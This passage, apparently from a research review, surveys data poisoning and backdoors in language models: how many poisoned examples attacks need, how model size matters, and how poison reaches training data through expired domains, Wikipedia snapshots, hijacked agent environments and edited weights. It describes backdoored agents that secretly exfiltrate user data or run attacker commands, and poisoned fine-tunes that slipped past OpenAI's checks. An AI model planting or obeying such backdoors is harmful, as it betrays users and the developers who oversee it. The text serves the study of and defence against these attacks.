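If that suspicion is right, more capable models might be easier to weaken. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a study from the non-profit research institute FAR AI, tested a related question. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. One set contained helpful answers to harmful requests. Another contained hostile answers about a politician, to imitate careless data collection. The last planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

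The first set is the most relevant to general weakness, though it goes further than PoisonedAlign because a model that learns from it may answer a plain harmful request, so an attacker would not need a jailbreak. The team measured how much each model's harmfulness rose during fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the score was 0.063 higher for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022) but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). FAR AI's blog post, *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), describes a clear and significant rise on all three datasets, a stronger claim than the paper's main analysis supports.

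Gemma 2 was the one family whose larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may be due to the small model rather than any special resistance in the large ones. With Gemma 2 excluded, the backdoor trend also became statistically significant after every pass through the data except the first. The team suggests that larger models may generally be more susceptible because they learn more from each example or because their safety training is easier to remove, but didn't test which is right. They fine-tuned all the open models with a form of LoRA, and the lowest poisoning rate above zero was 0.5%, so it's unknown whether the pattern holds for full fine-tuning or much lower poisoning rates.

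Other work partly supports this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are more susceptible to poison that makes them insert chosen content into their answers. Souly and colleagues needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents across model sizes, which isn't evidence that large models are easier to poison or that their size protects them.

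### Would a tester notice?

Shao and colleagues call their attack stealthy because the poisoned models do well on general ability tests, and the results in the table support this. But those tests contain no injected instructions, so they were unlikely to reveal the weakness. Prompt injection researchers routinely run tests with injected instructions. *LocalAlign* (2026), for instance, evaluates a defence against a standard set of injections that includes the same general styles, and against stronger attacks that adapt to the model.

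The poisoning would be fairly easy to spot on such a test, given a baseline to compare with. The paper's task-by-task results for Llama-3 on HH-RLHF average 0.39 before fine-tuning, 0.39 after clean fine-tuning and 0.66 after poisoned fine-tuning. A developer who ran the test before and after fine-tuning would see the jump. Someone who received only the finished model would find the poisoning harder to detect, because scores vary so much between clean models. The poisoned Llama-2 scored 0.39 on that dataset, the same as the clean Llama-3.

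The effect of poisoning also depends on the choice of tasks, so a test that covers only a few task pairs could easily miss it. When the original and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis, the clean and poisoned versions of Llama-3 both scored 0.93. When the original task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the injected task was hate detection, poisoning raised the score from 0.05 to 0.74.

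Tools that look for backdoors were little help. BAIT, which scans a model for a fixed planted response, scored the clean preference-trained model 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798, both above its alarm threshold of 0.90. Shao and colleagues did not test defences designed for prompt injection, such as fine-tuning that teaches a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, so it is unknown how much of the weakness these defences would remove.

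Finding a weakness also doesn't establish that somebody planted it. *Rapid Poison* points out that even harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safety behaviour, so a developer who sees more jailbreaks or injections succeed may reasonably blame an ordinary side effect. The cause matters less for deciding whether to release the model than for deciding whether to trust the data supplier again.

The FAR AI study tested whether poisoned models could get past OpenAI's controls. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models and, at the time, checked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for harmful behaviour. It detected and disabled the ones that had learned from the harmful answers. It did not check fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 this way, and moderately harmful ones got through. A version of GPT-4o with a strong political bias also got through.

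The check on GPT-4o also failed when the harmful behaviour was tied to a particular style of jailbreak prompt. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests in that style before fine-tuning and only 4% afterwards. According to the follow-up paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a jailbreak used this way also acts as a backdoor, because GPT-4 models trained this way answered ordinary prompts much as before. OpenAI's check caught the broad loss of safety but missed the narrower one. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test of a model's behaviour.

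## How much poisoned data does it take?

Until 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning usually expressed the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text.

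A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens for each weight. If an attacker needs a share r of the tokens, and each poisoned document has ℓ tokens, then a model with W weights requires

number of poisoned documents = r × 20W / ℓ

which grows in proportion to the size of the model. With r at 0.1% and documents of 1,680 tokens (the average in Souly and colleagues' experiments), the attacker needs about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million weights and 155,000 for one with 13 billion. For the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate that NIST cites, the figure is about 6.5 million. Zhang and colleagues' experiments could not show whether attacks really scale this way, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

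### A near-constant number

Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

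The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, the team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. Fluent text has low perplexity and random tokens have high perplexity. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

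The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor worked at least as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

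Although the number of documents needed was "near-constant", their effect varied somewhat with model size. In charts from the AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and that of the 7- and 13-billion-weight models by 400 to 500. The smallest model also picked up the backdoor last, about three-quarters of the way through training. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved much more alike. The smallest model's lag would fit Bowen and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn more from each poisoned example.

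Training models of the same size on half and double the usual amount of text is the clearest test of whether the amount of clean data matters. In the 600-million-weight model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with either amount of clean text.

A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its pretraining with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their proportion. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. The team suspects that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.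 Clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor, so the order of the data can also matter.

The team got a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved the same way. The threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in *The 'Sure' Trap* also held for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 and 8 billion weights. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest.

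The pretraining result is more surprising but also narrower. The team chose to test gibberish output partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, while behaviours such as writing insecure code usually show up only after further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Harder behaviours

Experiments in 2026 studied harder behaviours, mainly with agents, which are models that act by running commands or calling other software. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to add a malicious action next to the correct one whenever the trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as planted if its attack success rate reached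 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. When the team grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this was a much weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

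Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples ended with almost identical training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer watching the loss would not have known whether the attack had succeeded, and a researcher who ran the experiment once could have concluded either that it worked or that it failed.

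Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a comparable behaviour much earlier in training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that work at a computer's command line. The poisoned text was meant to make the agents run a command the attacker chose. They counted the attack as successful on a task if the agent ran that command in at least one of 32 attempts, which is a generous measure.

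With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% in all five runs. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. The rate was high only when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or around 500,000 documents for the 4-billion-weight model. At that level, the attack success rate for that model was 92.7% with a trigger that can turn up in ordinary requests, but only 10.5% with a rare string. For single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

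So 250 is not a universal number. It is harder to say how far the two pretraining studies disagree, because they differ in more than the behaviour. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them held slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250. Hu and colleagues also tested the agents after all the later training, while Souly and colleagues tested straight after pretraining. A rate of 0% could therefore mean that the model never learned the behaviour or that the later training removed it. Each result at a low document count comes from a single run, which probably explains why 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500 in the largest model.

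| Study | Training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion weights | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning, 1 and 8 billion weights | Answering harmful requests | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | Hidden malicious action | About 750 to 1,000 |
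| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining and clean later training, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | Running an attacker's command | More than 2,500 |

The near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore specific to a behaviour and a way of training. Adding clean data hardly changes the number within one set-up, but it varies at least twentyfold between set-ups, and nobody has a method for predicting it.

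Model size also mattered more for the agents than for gibberish. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so both the amount of poison and its share of the data were fixed. With the more effective trigger, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check. No published pretraining experiment appears to have repeated the poison-count test on models above 13 billion weights. The 2026 pretraining studies used smaller models and addressed more complicated questions.

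### When the percentage matters

Draganov and colleagues found a case in which doubling the number of poisoned examples did not make an attack more effective. Their Phantom Transfer attack aims to make a model favour a particular person, country or religion. Fine-tuning on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as fine-tuning on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The proportion of poisoned examples was 40% in both sets.

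They also found that the same number of poisoned examples could have very different effects, depending on the kind of request the examples were built on. The model named the favoured subject in more than half of its answers after training on 5,000 examples built on open-ended requests, but in less than 20% after training on 5,000 built on moderately open-ended requests.

The likely reason for the disagreement with Souly and colleagues is that this preference had no trigger. Suppose that a training set has n_p poisoned examples that show a trait and n_c clean examples that don't, and that a model cannot tell the two kinds apart by their inputs. If it shows the trait with probability p, its loss is

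−n_p log p − n_c log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = n_p / (n_p + n_c). That is the poisoned share, and it is 40% for both of Draganov and colleagues' sets. Every clean example pulls the model back towards its normal behaviour.

With a trigger, the model can tell clean and poisoned examples apart. As in the small classifier described earlier, clean examples don't change the trigger's weight, so the loss on triggered inputs is −n_p log p. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, however large n_c is. The attacker therefore needs only enough poisoned examples for training to bring p close to 1. This sketch simplifies real models, but it predicts that instilling a broad trait depends on the percentage of poisoned data, while planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples.

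Other evidence for the first half of that prediction is mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait nearly stopped the transfer. Three-quarters of the data was still poisoned, so the transfer of this broad trait did not depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

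The pretraining results in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) fit less well. The researchers poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one of two competing companies or products, again without a trigger, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to text that favoured the attacker's choice. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, that rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size, as a percentage rule would predict. But at 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

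The training sets grew with the models, at about 40 tokens per weight, so a fixed share meant more poison for a larger model. Similar amounts of poison raised the preference by similar amounts, even when the share differed tenfold. The rise was 9.5 points in the 65-million-weight model, trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens (a share of 0.01%), and 11.1 points in the 709-million-weight model, trained on about 280,000 (0.001%). With ten times as much poison in each model, the rises were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

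For this trait, which has no trigger, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Perhaps little of the clean web text ranked the two companies against each other, so little of it contradicted the poison. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide an effect of the poisoned share. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate these explanations.

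The percentage is on firmer ground for indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares of corrupted tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase Δ was close to

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants that they fitted to the results. Both changed with the size of the model and the length of training. There was no threshold count above which the damage suddenly appeared, and the team used larger shares than backdoor studies do because small ones have little effect on overall quality.

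Some published percentages don't show whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr's threshold for preference data, for instance, comes from a single dataset, so it is equally consistent with both.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Pallakonda and colleagues had already noticed that clean data can help the attacker by making a backdoor less likely to fire without its trigger. Both rules miss this because they treat clean data as either harmless to a backdoor or bad for it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

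Clarke and colleagues reported a stronger effect in November 2026. Some poisoned data did little or nothing by itself but planted a backdoor when they mixed it with clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained the trigger, a particular first name. None of the lists contained any German. The student model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German when it was trained on these lists alone. The team then added lists that the ordinary model had written in reply to requests without the name. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the student answered in German to 72% of test questions that contained the name and to none that didn't.

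The clean lists also made the training longer, so the team checked whether the extra training was the cause. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced a German rate of at most 4%. In another test, the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate was 0% when none were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were.

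The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In a second experiment, the poisoned answers were obsolete bird names, and the trait was writing like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B showed the trait in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that to 71.9%. The effect was much smaller in a third experiment, which used examples of a model gaming its tests. The share of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

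The image classifier was a small network trained on MNIST digits. The poisoned data consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The team tested the network on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch, a combination absent from the poisoned data. Without further clean data in training, the network labelled 9.8% of these test images as 7. When training also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it labelled 60.5% of them as 7, and almost none when the patch was absent. When the 9,000 additional images were clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, it labelled 6.2% of the patched test images as 7.

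On the digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean data. The clean images therefore made the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned, but did not create it. This effect is real, but less startling than the rise from 0% to 72% sounds.

### The conditions for the effect

The number-list experiment depended on a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the requests in nine versions of the experiment, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%.

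The clean data also had to resemble the poison. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to 0%. When the team replaced only half of the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers came from. In the experiment on gaming tests, a general instruction dataset still had some effect (9.7% misaligned answers), but a set of mathematics problems had none. Adding a large unrelated dataset might therefore weaken such a backdoor without removing it.

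The models still needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, needed a few thousand in a set of 30,000, and it could also learn the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Clean data therefore made a difference only when there was enough poison to teach the backdoor with its help, but not enough to teach it alone. The training algorithm also mattered. Gemma-3-4b never learned to answer in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

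Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. It has two input features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data can't show which one the trait goes with. The regression includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The task is a much larger feature than the trigger, which is a single name, so attributing the trait to the task incurs a smaller penalty. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the trigger may be present but the task isn't. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait. With them, the regression attributes the trait to the trigger instead.

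The regression reproduces the general shape of the results, including the peak at an intermediate mixture, the weaker effect of unrelated data and the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples. It does not explain why enough poison can work by itself, and it leaves out the training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis. Besides the digit classifier, they tested two small language models, nearly always with LoRA fine-tuning, and did no pretraining.

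### What could reconcile the findings

Most of the disagreement can be explained if the effect of clean data depends on how it relates to the poison. Clean examples that contradict a broad trait weaken it, so the percentage of poisoned data matters. When the attack uses a trigger, the number of poisoned examples matters instead, because clean examples without the trigger give the model little information about how to respond to triggered inputs. If the poisoned examples leave it unclear whether the trait belongs to the trigger or to the task, clean examples of the same task can help the attacker by teaching the model to associate the trait with the trigger.

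Studies that support the count were unlikely to encounter that last effect, because they never trained on poisoned data alone. In pretraining, nearly all the text lacked the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, every training set contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and *The 'Sure' Trap* used the same balance. Because the training data already included the contrast between examples with and without the trigger, more clean data could add little.

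Two findings still conflict. Clarke and colleagues found that more clean data lowered the rate again once the poisoned share was so low that a batch held less than one poisoned example on average. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, so almost all of its batches held none, yet it still learned the backdoor. A direct pairing of trigger and gibberish may be much easier to learn than a trait hidden in lists of numbers. Nobody has varied both the poisoned share and the difficulty of the learned behavior in the same experiment.

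Theory does not yet help much in predicting how much poisoned data an attack needs. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a very small classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned share π is small. In a linear model, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a model that can learn a new feature for the trigger, it grows as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Their tests on three image collections showed a similar advantage from feature learning.

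They present this as consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, and it helps explain why a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough. But their formula uses that share, not the number of poisoned documents, and assumes unlimited data, so it does not yield a constant number of documents. It also has no obvious counterpart in text, where a trigger phrase is usually either present or absent.

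## How could poison reach a real system, and has it?

In the experiments on quantity, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. An attacker outside the developer's organisation has to find a way to get them in. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a very large body of research had assumed attackers could do this, and tested whether an attacker could.

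### Who controls the data and the models

| Entry point | Who controls it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages collected for pretraining | Whoever owns or can edit each page | Developers who pretrain models, and everyone who builds on those models |
| Public datasets | The maintainers, and the owners of any pages the dataset links to | Researchers and developers who download the data |
| Data vendors and crowd workers | The vendor and its individual workers | Developers who buy examples or judgements for fine-tuning |
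| User feedback | Anyone who can use the service | Developers who train on ratings and conversations |
| Recorded agent activity | The developer runs the agent, but outsiders write the pages and tools it meets | Developers who train new agents on the recordings |
| Downloaded models | The publisher, and anyone able to replace the files | Companies that deploy or fine-tune the model |
| Insider access | Staff, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Everyone who uses the finished model |

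These positions give an attacker very different powers. The owner of a web page controls what it contains, but not whether a developer collects it or keeps it after filtering. A crowd worker can expect the customer to use the work, but usually supplies only a small part of the data. Someone who publishes a model controls all its weights, but has to persuade people to download it. An insider may already have access to the data, the training program and the weights.

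User feedback looks like the easiest route for an attacker, since it needs only an account. But in Rando and Tramèr's simulation, a dishonest annotator had to poison about 5% of the preference data to get a backdoor into the final model. If success depends on that share rather than the number of poisoned examples, one person would struggle to reach it on a service with millions of raters.

The entry point also doesn't determine what the attack does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, treats dataset hubs and model hubs as delivery channels and classifies each attack separately by its mechanism. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes saved models, training datasets, software packages and prompt templates in an agent's supply chain. Of these, only saved models and training datasets can carry a learned backdoor, while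 a compromised package carries code and a compromised template carries instructions.

### Datasets gathered from the web

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs make it hard to distribute the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures later and may receive something different from what the maintainer saw, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. An attacker can do this without a break-in by buying a domain name that its owner has stopped paying for, then changing what appears at the old addresses.

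Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found expired domains in all of them. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in PubFig, from 2010, compared with 0.3% in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. But COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already on sale for under $1,000 in total.

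To test whether so few images would matter, the team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attacker in this test could not change the captions, so the team had to find links whose captions already suited the attack, on domains that together cost no more than $1,000. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. A version meant to make an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

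Buying an expired domain would not have affected people who had already downloaded the dataset. To count later downloads, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They found more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but their server returned an error message instead of a picture.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that developers train on complete copies it publishes on a regular schedule, not on the live site. Volunteers often undo a malicious edit within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps the edit permanently. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would have survived into a copy. For the other language editions they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They did not edit Wikipedia themselves, and they expect that blocked accounts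 and limits on editing would hold a real attacker to a much smaller share of the encyclopedia.

Some maintainers responded by adding a cryptographic hash of each image to their datasets. Six of the datasets, all from the LAION and Conceptual Captions families, now have them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one, so a user can discard every image that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues also added this check, as an option, to the most popular download tool. The check discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. The check also can't help if a page was already malicious when the maintainer first visited it. Three datasets that appeared after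 the first version of the paper had no such hashes. Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia as well, and suggested holding back each copy so that trusted moderators could undo bad edits before its release.

### Recorded agent activity

Developers increasingly train agents on recordings of other agents. A strong "teacher" model browses websites or uses software tools, the developer records what it sees and does, and a cheaper "student" model learns from the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways poison could enter this process: a dishonest data supplier, a downloaded base model with a backdoor, and a new route they call environment poisoning.

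In environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output they control, without touching the dataset itself. If the teacher model follows those instructions while the developer is recording it, the recording becomes a poisoned training example. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which affects one session, this attack can change the behavior of a new model trained on the recording.

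The planted behaviour was to send a user's private information, or a description of the user's task, to an outside server. The team used two standard sets of agent tasks, one for retail customer service and one for web browsing.

| Entry point | Tasks | Poisoned examples (share of data) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Customer service | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Data supplier | Web browsing | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
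| Poisoned environment | Customer service | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | Web browsing | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 examples to 97% with 100. The poisoned agents were still useful. Fine-tuning on recordings from the poisoned environment raised the share of tasks the customer-service agent completed from 23% to 44%, so its developer would have seen a clear improvement.

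For the downloaded model, the team took agents that already had the backdoor and fine-tuned them on clean data. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in customer service and at 100% in web browsing. The starting models were trained on data that was 50% and 25% poisoned, much more than in the other tests. A publisher who controls the whole training run could poison that much of the data, but the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with less poison would survive fine-tuning as well.

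The results for environment poisoning should be read with care, because the tests showed the student the same hidden instructions that had hijacked the teacher, and an agent might obey those without any poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues checked this and found that, before fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing. The poisoned recordings evidently made the agents much easier to hijack. But fine-tuning also made them more capable, and Shao and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions better are more susceptible to injection. A student fine-tuned on clean recordings would therefore have been a better comparison than one that hadn't been fine-tuned.

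These experiments all took place in controlled environments. The researchers decided how often the teacher encountered the hidden instructions, while a real attacker would have to own pages or tools that the teacher visited or used often enough. In web browsing, the smallest number of directly poisoned examples that had any effect was 225. That is a lot of visits to one obscure website, but perhaps not a lot of uses for a tool that an agent relies on in every task.

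### Coding agents and stored weights

Coding agents are an obvious target because they can run commands on a developer's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. It focuses on the supply chain for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Earlier results suggest that post-training is a more practical target than pretraining. Pallakonda and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples to plant a hidden action in an agent during fine-tuning than Hu and colleagues needed during pretraining.

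Another Microsoft team published a method, called Lazarus, that uses no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into one with a hidden payload. This is model poisoning, and someone with access to stored weights could do it without retraining the model. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. A company that trains its own model on carefully chosen data is therefore still exposed.

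### What has happened outside the laboratory

No one has publicly confirmed that poisoned data planted a harmful backdoor in any major deployed model. The existing evidence varies greatly in strength.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers poison a model they control and measure the result. Examples include the agent experiments by Boisvert and colleagues and Lazarus, which Microsoft has not seen any attacker use. Carlini and colleagues also studied delivery outside the laboratory. Their domain purchases and download logs show that real users would have fetched the attacker's files, but they tested the poison's effect only on their own copy.

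Several public experiments have shown how little it costs to poison an existing model. In July 2026 the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear did it in about an hour for less than $100, according to the Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026). After fine-tuning on ten examples, an open-weight model regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even on unfamiliar subjects. Antipov gives no success rate and mentions no trigger, so the model may have written insecure code in general, which an ordinary code review is more likely to find than a backdoor. Paxton-Fear also said that larger models were easier to alter. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar difference between their smallest model and the larger ones. With 200 poisoned examples, the success rate was 47% in a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100%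 in models with 7 to 32 billion.

Antipov describes an earlier experiment in which David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by the codebase a file came from. In both cases, ordinary users would supply the trigger in the course of their work.

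These experiments show that someone who can fine-tune a model can cheaply make it dangerous. They don't test whether anyone would choose that model over the original, or whether outsiders could get the same examples into someone else's training data. AISLE argues that a single compromised code repository might be enough to do this, and cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a backdoor in a code model.

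In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. No published measurement shows that the movement has damaged a model. It aims for indiscriminate poisoning, the kind for which the share of corrupted data seems to matter most. Even 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token training set would be 11 billion tokens, all of which would have to get past the developer's filters. A few hundred documents could still matter if they consistently taught one narrow behaviour, which a crowd posting assorted falsehoods is not doing.

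Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. This shows that attackers can publish on a hub that many companies trust, and a poisoned model could arrive by the same route. But the 400 models are cases of malware, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes from hidden behaviour that a model has learned, so they are not evidence that poisoning is already common.

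The absence of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for them. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of split-view poisoning, meaning domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset, the only match was a domain trader showing advertisements. In the other, they found 175 to 183 million altered images, inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, and saw nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against split-view poisoning in those two datasets up to 2022, but the search didn't cover poisoned text, dishonest vendors or insiders. A successful backdoor would also probably go unrecorded until someone used it and an investigator traced the damage back to training.

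### Does poisoning favour the defender?

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", despite the finding that about 250 documents can be enough. It mainly argues that the hard part for attackers is getting any material they control into a particular developer's training data. Quantity is less of an obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

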